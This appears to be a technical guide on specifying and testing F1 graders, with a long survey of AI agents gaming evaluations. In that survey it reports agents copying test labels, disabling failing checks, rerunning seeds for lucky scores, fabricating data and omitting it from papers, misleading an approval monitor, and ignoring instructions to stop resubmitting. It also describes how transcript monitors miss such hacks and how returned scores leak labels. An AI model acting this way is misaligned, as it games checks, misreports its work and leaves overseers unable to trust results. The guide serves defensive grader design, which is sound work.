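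| Compare models before anyone has chosen a threshold | ROC area | Average precision, with the prevalence |
| Rank items when people can check only the top of the list | Average precision | Precision among as many items as people can check |
| Catch as much as possible within a limit on false alarms | Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate on the test set |
| Supply probabilities for others to act on | Log loss | Log loss of always reporting the prevalence |
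| Make decisions, or reward single answers in training, when the costs of errors are known | Expected cost | Cost of the cheapest constant answer |
| Choose a language-model judge to compare models | Balanced accuracy | MCC at the prevalence expected in the comparison |
| Choose a language-model judge to publish rates | Averaged F1 | Reported rate beside the true rate |
| Check whether a grader agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other | Kappa | Averaged F1, for the grader and the experts |

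## What AI agents have done to graders

Naming one F1 formula and balancing the test set protect a grader against constant answers and biased models. AI agents are harder to guard against, because they can work on a task for days, read the scoring code and submit hundreds of attempts. Several groups have studied this since 2025, and they report many cases in which an agent exploited a badly defined score, a pattern in the data or access to the labels, but hardly any in which it exploited the difference between two F1 formulas.

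### Cases that involve F1

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes the closest thing to a direct test. The experiment studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two programs that carry out research projects from plan to finished paper. The task was to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. The instructions described two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours.

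The researchers then put wrong labels on 30% of the test sequences with the most shapes, or on 30% of those with the most colours, so that one measure was lower than the other. For a simple classifier, the gap was 3.4 points in the first case and 5.0 in the second. A program could make its results look better by reporting only the higher measure. The table shows what the two programs reported in ten runs of each kind.

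| Program | Listed first | Higher measure | Shape only | Colour only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Colour | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Shape | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Colour | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Shape | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Colour | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Shape | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
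| The AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Colour | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Shape | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Neither program ever reported the colour measure alone, although it scored higher in 40 of the 80 runs. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the list. When the shape measure came first, it used only that measure in all 20 runs and, according to its logs, chose it during planning, before it had any results. The only hint that a program favoured the higher score is in the fourth row, where three runs left out the lower-scoring measure. A difference that large between the third and fourth rows would occur by chance about one time in ten.

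The AI Scientist v2 ignored both measures in 16 of its 40 runs and reported something else, such as F1, the training loss or a measure it had invented. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse, but a developer who compared the resulting papers would be comparing different scores. The problem arose because both programs chose and calculated their own metric. Both ran on models that are now old, so the experiment is weak evidence of what current agents would do with the same choice.

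*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentPressureBench, a collection of 34 machine-learning tasks, three of which use F1 or micro F1. In one of these three, which asks for the positions of characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 read the public labels in its workspace and turned them into predictions. It reached an F1 of 1.00 on the public test items and 0.00 on the private ones. The problem was access to the labels rather than the use of F1, since copying the labels gives a perfect score under any metric.

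No agent is known to have exploited the materials-science grader that kept the highest of several F1 scores, so there is little direct evidence on F1 variants. One reason may be that nobody seems to have given agents an ambiguous F1 specification and counted how many pick the formula that gives them the highest score. Evidence on other scores is much stronger, and much of it applies to F1, which shares their weaknesses.

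### Scores that reward doing nothing

Several graders that Li and colleagues audited for HackBench give a good score to the equivalent of model N, the filter that always answers "safe".

- In a video task, a model sees ten frames of moving digits and predicts the next ten. Most of each frame is black, and the grader measures the error pixel by pixel. A nearly black prediction therefore beats a real one that puts the digits slightly in the wrong place.
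- In a task on transcribing Persian and Bengali text, the grader divides the number of wrong, missing and extra characters by the length of the true text. A model that outputs nothing has an error rate of exactly 1, while one that outputs too much can have a rate between 1.5 and 3.
- In a simulation of a one-legged robot that should learn to hop, a robot that stands still collects about 1,000 points per episode for not falling over.

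In all three cases, the fault is in the definition of the score, and it shows up when you calculate what an empty or constant submission would earn. Most of the flaws on the list were found by reading the graders, so they show what an agent could do. The video task also has evidence from a run, in which an agent saved a model called "ZeroPredictor".

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own evaluation logs for successful cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) distinguishes solution contamination, where an agent finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. The highest rate of cheating was on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where the agent must exploit a known software vulnerability. The grader checked only for an effect on the target server,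 such as a crash. In at least 4.8% of the logs, the agent produced that effect by cruder means than the intended exploit, such as flooding the server with data.

In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs in real software, and unit tests determine whether the fixes work. At least 0.2% of the logs contained successful grader gaming. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check fail, but it disabled the check instead. According to CAISI, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with changes like this, and the other four models passed none.

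These percentages are lower bounds, since people confirmed every case but may have missed others. They also average over very different tasks. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the problem was mainly in those tasks. An evaluator who looks only at the overall rate could miss a task that almost every capable model passes by cheating.

### Patterns that survive balancing

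Balanced labels did not protect the data in a study from Anthropic's research programme. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open research problem, namely how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

recovered gap = (student's score − weak model's score) / (score with true labels − weak model's score)

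For example, if the weak model is right 70% of the time and the strong model would reach 90% after training on true labels, a student that is right 80% of the time recovers half of the gap. Like the rescaled F1, this score is 0 for a result that required no new method.

The agents worked on three binary tasks: deciding which of two chat replies people prefer, whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. The researchers removed all labels from the agents' workspaces and did the scoring on a separate server. For the programming task, they also balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that the agents could not infer the label from difficulty alone.

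In the mathematics task, the agents also found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could label solutions by counting answers. In the programming task, the solutions came from several language models, and the agents learned to group them by model. Some groups contained more correct solutions than others, so an item's source helped predict its label, as with the forum and support-desk messages described earlier. Balancing by difficulty did not prevent this.

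Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs they were supposed to judge. This gives accurate labels and would be the best approach in many settings, but it defeated the purpose here because the researchers wanted to know how much a strong model can learn from weak supervision. Unlike the first two shortcuts, which exploited the data, this one exploited a gap in the task's rules.

Researchers often use a second test set, from a different source or level of difficulty, to expose shortcuts. Each dataset had one, but on mathematics and programming, the methods that relied on patterns in the data scored well on it too, presumably because the same patterns occurred there. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat task, which had proved harder to exploit, and tried two of the resulting methods on the other two tasks. One worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics.

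The agents in the study also made legitimate progress. On the chat task, they recovered 97% of the gap in five days, while two of the researchers had recovered 23% in seven days of tuning earlier methods. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted such patterns on purpose. In two of its three tasks, an agent must predict a number from 50 measurements. In one, several rows belong to the same entity, such as a user, and the same users appear in the training data and the public test set. An agent can look up a user's average instead of learning how the measurements relate to the outcome. In the other, each public test row has near-copies in the training data. A hidden test set contains only new users or rows, so the lookup fails there.

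Seven agents worked on the tasks. Language models judged whether each final solution relied on the shortcut, and they classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the task with repeated users and 72.5% for the one with near-copies. It is debatable whether this should count as cheating when nobody has told the agent that the solution must work for new users. But in most of the runs classified as hacking, the agents themselves had named the shortcut or questioned their method. The shortcut improved scores because of how the researchers had split the data.

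### Lucky scores

In the third BaitBench task, the labels are coin flips and the measurements are random noise, so there is no pattern to learn. No method can be right more than half the time on new items, but an agent can reach a high public score by trying many times and keeping the best result. In the smallest version, which has 20 public test items, the best of 100 random sets of guesses would get about 77% right on average. With 20,000 items, the best of 100 would get only about 51% right. The judges classified 16.3% of the runs on this task as reward hacking, though they agreed with each other less often than on the other two tasks.

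Agents in the weak-to-strong study did something similar with real models. They could submit as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring version, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Agents also used the scores to work out the true labels of some test items. Both exploits required repeated feedback but not direct access to the labels.

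An agent can raise its F1 score by retraining a model with different random seeds and submitting the best result, and this works especially well when the positive class is small. Suppose an agent retrains model D many times, and each version has the same error rates but makes its mistakes on different messages. The F1 scores would vary around 0.636, with a standard deviation of about 0.035. The best of ten versions would score about 0.69 and the best of 100 about 0.72, although none is better than the original. With ten times as many messages of each class, the best of 100 would score only about 0.66. Real retrained models share many of their mistakes, so the gains would be smaller.

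Wen and colleagues report that limiting the number of submissions suppressed these exploits only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still exploited the scores. In the example above, even ten submissions would be enough to add about 0.05 to model D's F1.

Agents can exploit a language model judge in the same way, because its scores for the same text vary. Agents asked to gather evidence for an article have instead resubmitted the article almost unchanged until it received a high score, and continued after researchers asked them to return to the research.

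Sometimes the agent's own software makes the selection. Luo and colleagues had The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory each pick which experiment to report from sets of five, ranked by their results on training and validation data. They then reversed the order of the test results. The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results in none of 200 trials before the reversal and in 49% afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both programs' selection routines had access to the test results, so they could pick experiments that did well on the test set by luck.

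### Labels and scoring code within reach

Each workspace in AgentPressureBench contains the labels of the public test items, so an agent can use them to raise its public score. A simulated user reports that score after each round and demands a better one, for up to 30 rounds. A private test set shows whether performance has really improved. Chen, Lau and colleagues ran 13 models three times on each of the 34 tasks, for a total of 1,326 runs, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the code exploited the public labels.

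GPT-5.4 flagged exploits in 403 runs, or 30%, according to the paper's results section, though the conclusion gives the number as 462. Every task had at least one flagged run. Of the rounds with exploits, 52.6% involved copying the labels and 47.0% involved training on them; some involved both. Human reviewers checked 214 judgements and disagreed with 17. In 15 of those, GPT-5.4 had missed an exploit, so the true rate is probably higher.

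More capable models exploited the labels more often. After five rounds, the rank correlation between a model's private score and its exploitation rate was 0.77. A grader that seems safe with today's agents may therefore fail with stronger ones. In a smaller experiment with 12 runs per setting, user pressure also raised the share of runs that exploited the labels within five rounds, from a quarter when the user was polite to three quarters when the user demanded more with rows of exclamation marks.

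An agent that reports its own results can also replace the test data. In five of 20 runs on another version of the shape task, The AI Scientist v2 used a small part of the data or made up its own. In four of these runs, it reported accuracy between 97% and 100%, although wrong labels in the official test set limited honest scores to about 70% or 80%. Luo and colleagues note that it sometimes did not mention the change in the finished paper.

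Simple protections work against some of these actions. Agents in CAISI's logs edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but gained nothing because the grader restored the original files before scoring. Hiding the scoring criteria may also help. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an analysis of 100 research tasks, reports almost no deliberate exploitation of its language-model judge, whose criteria the agents never saw. In the closest case, an agent supported its conclusion with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.71, calculated on data it had simulated using an effect strength it chose itself.

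### A grader designed to resist gaming

In August 2026, Anthropic's research programme published a follow-up with much stronger safeguards, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test items. A monitor had to approve the training code before a separate program scored the result.

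For each behaviour, the score combined three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the grader calculated the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the new model had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A model that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get 0, while the ordinary average would be 0.60. Agents therefore could not make up for a failure on one benchmark by exploiting another. A further benchmark, which the agents did not know existed, tested whether the improvement carried over.

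After the runs, another monitor searched the transcripts for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each suspected case in full. This process flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved an attempt to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, ranked in the top three for its behaviour, and none became the method the researchers reported.

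The rate can't be compared directly with those of the other studies, which used different tasks and definitions of cheating. It also includes only detected cases. The agents and the final reviewer were the same model, and the researchers say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The grader's check on general abilities allowed larger losses than it seemed to. To prevent agents from damaging these abilities, the grader rejected a method if the new model did clearly worse on any of three ability tests, meaning that its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below that of the original model. The tests had only 200 or 300 items each, so a score could fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before a method failed. On the 200-item test of following instructions, the reported method scored lower than the original model for all ten behaviours, and for five of them the loss was between 9.5 and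 12 points. Such losses can occur without any cheating, because the search for a higher score can use up whatever loss a pass/fail check allows, and a check on a small test set can allow a large one.

### Telling agents not to cheat

The studies disagree about how much a prohibition helps. In AgentPressureBench, all 12 runs with the standard instructions exploited the public labels. Nine of 12 still did when the instructions said to treat the labels as part of a held-out test set. Only one did when the instructions explicitly prohibited using the labels for training, tuning or prediction. Li and colleagues also report that, in preliminary experiments, agents rarely cheated when the instructions prohibited reward hacking.

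In BaitBench, by contrast, a rule that warned against leakage, duplicates and repeated users lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by about eight percentage points. Asking agents to assess each experiment's validity as they recorded it made no difference.

The disagreement may come from the kind of shortcut rather than the choice of models, since both experiments included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent can easily recognise and avoid copying an answer file, but predicting a user's outcome from the same user's earlier outcomes is ordinary modelling, and whether it is legitimate depends on what the model is for. If so, instructions are better at stopping agents from copying labels than from exploiting a badly split dataset. However, the AgentPressureBench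 result is based on 12 runs per wording, and HackBench gives no figures for its observation.

### Catching cheats in the transcript

When prevention fails, a developer can have a language model read the agent's transcript to look for cheating. HackBench measures how well this works. Its transcripts come from GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 agents working on 13 research tasks. In 41 of the 169 transcripts, the agent cheated on its own. This happened too rarely and in too few ways, so GLM-5.2 made the other 128 by inserting cheating commands into an existing transcript and adjusting the later outputs to match. Two other models checked the results, and people settled the cases where those models disagreed.

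The inserted hacks follow a list of eight categories. The table's last column, which is not part of that list, shows the main weak point in each example.

| Category | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Writing a results file with a perfect score | Access |
| Grader hijack | Editing the grader to keep the best seed instead of the mean | Access |
| Label leakage | Adding the test set to the training data | Access |
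| Omission | Reporting the best version of a model when the task requires the last | Access |
| Synthetic substitution | Replacing the required evaluation model with a smaller one | Access |
| Skipping the work | Presenting stored predictions from older methods as a new method | Definition |
| Overfitting | Matching predictions to the known class shares of the test set | Data |
| Measurement exploit | Returning dummy text to make a language-model server look faster | Definition |

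The researchers chose most of the hacks in the table, so it does not show which hacks are common. In addition, the agents' reward depended only on changes to the files for four of the five ResearchGym tasks, and was always 0 for the weak-to-strong task. HackBench is therefore better evidence about monitors than about how often agents cheat a working grader.

The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 of 64.9%. Flagging every command would give an average F1 of at most 8.4%, because on average only 4.4% of the commands in a transcript are hacks. But the monitor missed more than a quarter of the hacks in an average transcript. The natural hacks may also be easier to detect than those in unselected runs, because GPT-5.6 Sol found the candidates and any hack it overlooked is missing from the set.

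The lack of honest runs in HackBench is a larger gap, because a monitor could easily flag more honest runs than dishonest ones. Suppose 2.4% of runs involve cheating, as in Anthropic's follow-up, and a monitor catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of honest runs. Out of 1,000 runs, it would flag about 19 dishonest and 49 honest ones, so almost three quarters of the flagged runs would be honest.

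Luo and colleagues tested a monitor on four kinds of methodological fault, with 100 faulty and 100 sound projects for each. The monitor's F1 was 0.48 when it was given only the finished paper and 0.75 when it was also given the logs and code, and the researchers recommend that journals require logs and code. The improvement is real, since accuracy also rose from 51% to 74%. But half of the projects were faulty, so a monitor that always answered "faulty" would have an F1 of 0.667. The monitor with the logs and code scored only 0.08 higher, and it flagged 30% of the sound projects as faulty.

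## Writing the specification and testing the grader

If the whole specification for the message filter is "pass if F1 is at least 0.85", model N, which always answers "safe", passes under three of the five readings of "F1". Model D fails under binary F1 for "unsafe", the reading that suits the task. The specification needs to define the score and justify the threshold.

### From one line to a full specification

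The purpose comes first, because most of the other fields depend on it. Reinke, Tizabi and Maier‐Hein (2025), in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, describe Metrics Reloaded, a framework that more than 70 experts developed for choosing scores in medical imaging. Users answer questions about their problem, such as whether the classes are imbalanced, and the framework recommends suitable scores. Few competition organisers seem to choose scores this way. For more than half of the biomedical image analysis competitions between 2018 and 2022, the organisers gave no reason for their choice of score, and for another quarter they said only that it was common.

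For the filter, suppose that people will read every message it flags. They need it to catch at least 60% of the unsafe messages, and they will stop trusting it if more than half of its flags are wrong. The specification could then read as follows:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether a filter is good enough to select messages for human review. |
| Positive class | "unsafe" |
| Formula | F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), using the counts for "unsafe" |
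| Class list | "safe" and "unsafe". Any other answer counts as the wrong one of the two. |
| Undefined values | If the filter flags nothing, precision and F1 are 0. If the test set has no unsafe messages, the grader stops with an error. |
| Unit | One message. The filter sees each message separately. |
| Threshold rule | The filter submits labels, not probabilities. |
| Pooling | One confusion matrix for all messages, from one run of the filter |
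| Held-out set | 900 safe and 100 unsafe messages, the shares expected in use, in random order. No two come from the same conversation, and nobody has used them for training, tuning or feedback. |
| Companion scores | Precision and recall for "unsafe" |
| Pass mark | The lower end of the interval for F1 is at least 0.55, recall is at least 0.60 and precision is at least 0.50. |
| Interval | 95% percentile bootstrap over messages, 10,000 samples, random seed 1 |
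| Library and version | Python 3.14, grading script 1.0.0, checked against scikit-learn 1.9.1 |

Reinke and colleagues advise against relying on a single score, but a second score helps only if it measures something different. Three of the competitions based their final rankings on two scores that were the same quantity under different names. F1, for example, is called the Dice similarity coefficient in medical imaging. The Jaccard index, TP / (TP + FP + FN), is a different formula but always ranks models in the same order as F1, so it would add nothing here either.

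A specification should give the score's formula even if the score has an established name. In *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026), a test specification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a model looks at an image of DNA sequencing data and decides whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct. The specification calls the score an "unweighted detection cost function", while NIST's *AITE Overview*, which lists the institute's tests, calls it "Average Error Rate". The formula is the mean of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, or 1 minus balanced accuracy, but a reader who saw only the second name might take it to mean the share of wrong answers. The specification also defines both errors in words. A miss means that the model wrongly accepts the list, so the positive class is clearly the lists that contain an error.

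### Reference code

A few lines of Python are enough to fix the meaning of the formula, the class list and the undefined values:

```python
def count(truth, answers):
    tp = fp = fn = tn = 0
    for t, a in zip(truth, answers, strict=True):
        if t == "unsafe":
            if a == "unsafe": tp += 1
            else: fn += 1
        elif t == "safe":
            if a == "safe": tn += 1
            else: fp += 1
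        else:
            raise ValueError("unknown true label")
    return tp, fp, fn, tn

def f1_unsafe(tp, fp, fn, tn):
    if tp + fn == 0:
        raise ValueError("no unsafe messages in the test set")
    return 2 * tp / (2 * tp + fp + fn)
```

The first function builds the confusion matrix, and the second calculates the score from it. An unreadable answer to a safe message counts as a false alarm. Setting `strict=True` stops the program if there are more labels than answers. Without it, Python would ignore the extra labels, and a filter that answered only the first ten messages would get a score for those ten.

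### Cases with known answers

Before anyone uses the grader, its builder should run it on submissions whose scores are easy to work out by hand.

| Submission | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fault that would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 0.583 | 0.700 | 0.636 | Wrong positive class or wrong average |
| Model N, which never predicts "unsafe" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Skipping undefined values |
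| Always "unsafe" | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.182 | Wrong positive class or wrong average |
| The true labels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Answers and labels in different orders |
| Only unreadable answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dropping unreadable answers |
| Any answers, on a set without unsafe messages | Error | Error | Error | Inventing a score for an absent class |
| Model D with one answer missing | Error | Error | Error | Scoring only part of the set |

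Submitting the true labels is the most obvious test, but it reveals little about the formula because all five readings of "F1" give a perfect score. Submitting Model D's answers is more useful because they get a different score under each reading. But their F1 can't show whether the programmer has swapped the labels and the answers, because swapping them only exchanges false positives with false negatives. This leaves F1 at 0.636 but changes precision from 0.583 to 0.700, so the test should also check precision and recall.

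A grader that averages over classes also needs a test case in which a listed class is absent. Suppose the true labels of three messages are "safe", "safe" and "unsafe", and a filter labels them "safe", "unsafe" and "unsafe". Each class has an F1 of 0.667, so the mean is also 0.667. If the class list also includes "unclear" and the grader scores it 0, the mean drops to 0.444. Baygin and colleagues get the same two values from scikit-learn, once by letting it infer the classes and once by listing three classes. The specification has to state which value the grader should return.

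### Submissions that should fail

Next, the builder should submit uninformed baselines, both constant answers and random guesses, all of which must fail. If the task comes with a starting solution, as it often does for research agents, the builder should submit that unchanged too.

Testing the grader with good submissions cannot replace submitting the unchanged baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues checked their ResearchGym tasks by putting the withheld method back into each paper's code, and reproduced the published scores with small deviations. This is a good way to check that the grader calculates scores correctly, but a grader that takes the highest of several F1 scores, like the wrapper Li and colleagues found around one of these tasks, would pass good methods too. Only submitting the unchanged baseline would show that such a grader counts it as an improvement over itself.

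The builder can test the grader between the baselines and the pass mark by scoring a deliberately mediocre model. Its predictions can be made from the true labels, for example by keeping 50 of the 100 unsafe flags and adding 100 false alarms. Its F1 should be exactly 0.400, which is better than guessing but too low to pass.

This test can also reveal costs that don't match the purpose. In NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026), a model sees three frames from a video and decides whether an emergency is taking place. The score is a cost, so lower is better, and the specification rescales it so that the best constant answer scores 1. It counts a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a miss and assumes that 1% of cases are emergencies, which gives

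cost = miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

A model that misses 10% of emergencies and raises false alarms in 1% of other cases would score 19.9. A model that always answers "no" would score only 1, which is better. The test has 3,000 cases, so each false alarm adds at least 0.66, and two are enough to make any model worse than always answering "no". But according to the introduction, a slow response can lead to deaths, while a false alarm only makes a dispatcher look at some images. The ratio is the same in the text and the table of costs, so it may be deliberate, but it looks reversed. If a miss were weighted 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, the first model would score 0.15 and easily beat the one that always answers "no".

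### Shuffled labels and a second program

Shuffling removes any connection between the answers and the labels, so every submission should score about as well as random guessing. Model D flags 12% of the messages, so its F1 after shuffling should be about 0.11 and should nearly always fall between 0.05 and 0.17. If it stays near 0.636, the grader may be reading an old copy of the labels or returning a stored result.

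When the positive items come in runs, it is better to shuffle the program's answers than the labels. Point adjustment credits a program with a whole faulty segment for a single alarm. This gives random alarms a high score only if the segments stay intact, and shuffling the labels would break them up and hide the problem.

A similar test for agents is to give them a copy of the task with shuffled labels in both the training and the test data. An agent that still scores well must have obtained the test labels, interfered with the grader or selected a lucky result. NIST's *Background*, an introduction to cheating on evaluations, mentions researchers who built impossible versions of common benchmarks for this purpose and found that some leading models cheated in most cases.

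Finally, a second program should return the same scores, but this check is useful only if the program is independent. Baygin and colleagues checked the values in their guide 205 times but counted only 202 checks as independent, because the other three repeated the same arithmetic. Ideally, someone who has read the specification but not the code should write the second program. If the two programs' scores differ, the specification is probably unclear. The comparison should include many small confusion matrices with zeros in them, since ordinary data rarely trigger the undefined cases. For example, on a set without unsafe messages, scikit-learn can return 0 where the reference code stops with an error.

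None of these tests checks the labels or the program that extracts answers from a model's output. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and their evaluation institutes, recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample (*Best Practice*, 2026). For the filter, someone could read all 80 messages that model D gets wrong and a random selection of the others.

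### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark has to be well above 0.182, the best uninformed score, and the filter's purpose narrows the range further. A filter that only just meets the readers' needs, with a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.50, has an F1 of 0.545, which rounds to 0.55. The original mark of 0.85 would require about 85 catches and 15 false alarms, a much better performance than the readers asked for.

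An F1 of 0.55 doesn't guarantee that a filter meets both needs. One that catches 95 unsafe messages and raises 135 false alarms has an F1 of 0.576, but most of its flags are wrong. The specification therefore sets minimum values for precision and recall too. A filter that meets both minimums will almost always have a measured F1 of at least 0.55, so an F1 condition on the measured score would be nearly redundant. The condition applies to the lower end of the interval instead, which makes it harder for a filter to pass by luck. A filter whose true F1 was exactly 0.55 would pass about half of the time if the measured score had to reach 0.55, but only about once in 40 times if the lower end had to.

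We can check the result against models N and D. Model N fails with an F1 of 0. Model D has an interval of about 0.56 to 0.71 and meets both minimums, so it narrowly passes. The cautious filter, which catches 50 unsafe messages and raises nine false alarms, has almost the same F1 as model D but fails because its recall is too low and its interval starts below 0.55.

The stricter rule will also reject some good filters. A filter with the same true error rates as model D would pass on only a little over half of test sets this size. With 2,300 messages, 230 of them unsafe, it would pass about 90% of the time. A builder who can't collect more messages has to choose between rejecting many good filters and accepting more bad ones, and should make that choice before seeing any results.

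### What to log

Filters that behave very differently can get the same score. A score of 0.64 could come from model D, from a filter that catches 47 of the 100 unsafe messages without a false alarm, or from one that catches all 100 and raises 114 false alarms. The grader should therefore store the full confusion matrix for every submission, from which both precision and the recall for each class can be computed. According to Opitz, recall for each class can be used to estimate precision on data with different class shares, but precision can't be used to estimate recall in this way.

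Checking the share of items that a model assigns to each class is the quickest way to spot a biased model. Model N flags nothing, and the clinical models with misleadingly high F1 scores flagged almost every note. If the share moves steadily towards 0% or 100% during training, that is a reason to stop and read some answers, even if the reward is rising.

The log should contain the four counts as well as F1 for each source, language and range of message lengths. Anyone can then calculate recall and specificity for each group and spot a filter that relies on the source instead of the text.

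The International Network also recommends keeping each model's inputs and outputs, the versions of the model and the code, and all settings. Each log should have a label showing whether it comes from debugging, development or the final test, so that nobody confuses them later.

Checking whether published figures are consistent with each other can reveal errors. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 50 positive and 150 negative items, a recall of 0.84, a specificity of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.9133. That recall and specificity mean that 42 positives and 141 negatives were classified correctly, so the accuracy should be 183/200, or 0.915. At least one of the figures must therefore be wrong or come from a different calculation, such as an average over folds. The check is stricter when scores are reported to more decimals. In another example, nine combinations of counts fit the three scores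 at two decimals, but only one fits at four.

### Returning scores and changing the metric

Precise scores help auditors, but they also help an agent find out the labels. Suppose an agent submits model D's answers and then changes one answer from "safe" to "unsafe". If the message is unsafe, F1 rises from 0.636 to 0.643, and if it is safe, F1 falls to 0.633. A score with three decimals therefore reveals one label per submission. If the grader rounds to the nearest 0.05, it returns 0.65 in all three cases. An agent could still look for a set of answers close to a rounding boundary, so rounding only slows it down. Wen and colleagues found that a limit on submissions has the same weakness unless it is extremely strict.

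The final decision therefore needs data that have never been used for feedback. As a starting point, the International Network suggests trying a few items by hand, using 70 to 80% of the data for tuning, and keeping 20 to 30% for the final evaluation. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says absolute size matters more. For a rare class, this split would leave too few examples for the final test. Of the 1,000 messages, it would leave only 20 to 30 unsafe ones. The specification keeps all 1,000 for the final test, so the developer needs a separate set for feedback.

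The final test should run only once for each filter and return only "pass" or "fail". If a developer could submit ten versions, each with a true F1 of exactly 0.55 and independent errors, the chance that at least one would meet the F1 condition by luck would be about 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single version.

If the metric has to change midway, for example because someone finds a fault in it, the builder should write the new rule without looking at which submissions it favours. The builder should then rescore all the stored predictions, publish the old and new scores side by side, and recalculate the pass mark. When the grader supplies the reward in training, the old grader should keep running for comparison, because a jump in the reward may come only from the new formula.

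The International Network recommends version numbers such as 1.0.0, where the first number changes with a major redesign and the last with a bug fix. This can be misleading for a grader, because correcting the positive class is a bug fix but would change model D's score from 0.955 to 0.636. A safer rule is to change the first number whenever any stored submission would get a different score.

### Whether to disclose the formula

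The main argument against disclosing the formula is that it shows an agent which errors the grader ignores. An agent told that the score is binary F1 knows that correctly passing safe messages earns nothing. An agent that reads the whole grading script may also find a way around it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests adding scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about, such as running a program on new inputs to catch a solution that only stores the expected outputs.

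However, developers need the formula to do honest work. The best threshold for F1 is usually different from the best threshold for accuracy, so a developer who has to guess the metric may lose to a worse model whose threshold happens to suit it. Hidden or unclear rules also make results harder to compare. CAISI learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran a programming benchmark without internet access, while it had been running the same benchmark with access. In its hacking test, CAISI had forbidden models to use any information they were not given, although it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. A model that obeyed the rule was therefore at a disadvantage. CAISI now advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others.

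Keeping an F1 formula secret also doesn't work well if the grader returns scores, because two submissions are enough to identify the formula. Always answering "unsafe" scores 0.182 on binary F1 for "unsafe", 0.091 on averaged F1, and 0.100 on accuracy. Always answering "safe" scores 0, 0.474, and 0.900 on the same metrics. An agent trying to game the score will make these two submissions, while an honest developer may not think to. If knowing the formula is enough to pass without doing the task, the builder should replace the formula, because a biased model could pass by accident without knowing it.

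The best solution is usually to publish the formula and withhold the data. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme that does this, which includes the genome and emergency tests. NIST publishes each test's specification but runs the models itself, on data their developers never see. The results include the metric, the scores and their uncertainty. The programme started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model, so there is no evidence yet of how well it resists gaming. But because the formulas are public, anyone can already work out how heavily the emergency test penalises a false alarm and question that weighting.

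For the message filter, the builder can publish the whole specification except the exact class counts, saying only that the class shares match those expected in use. The builder keeps the messages, labels and any extra checks secret. Hidden checks are compatible with CAISI's advice to state every rule, as long as they test the stated aim. It is fair to test the filter on a second set of messages from another source, because a good filter should also work there, but a secret limit on false alarms is unfair because a developer who knew about it would have chosen a different threshold. The builder can disclose in the specification that hidden checks exist without describing them.

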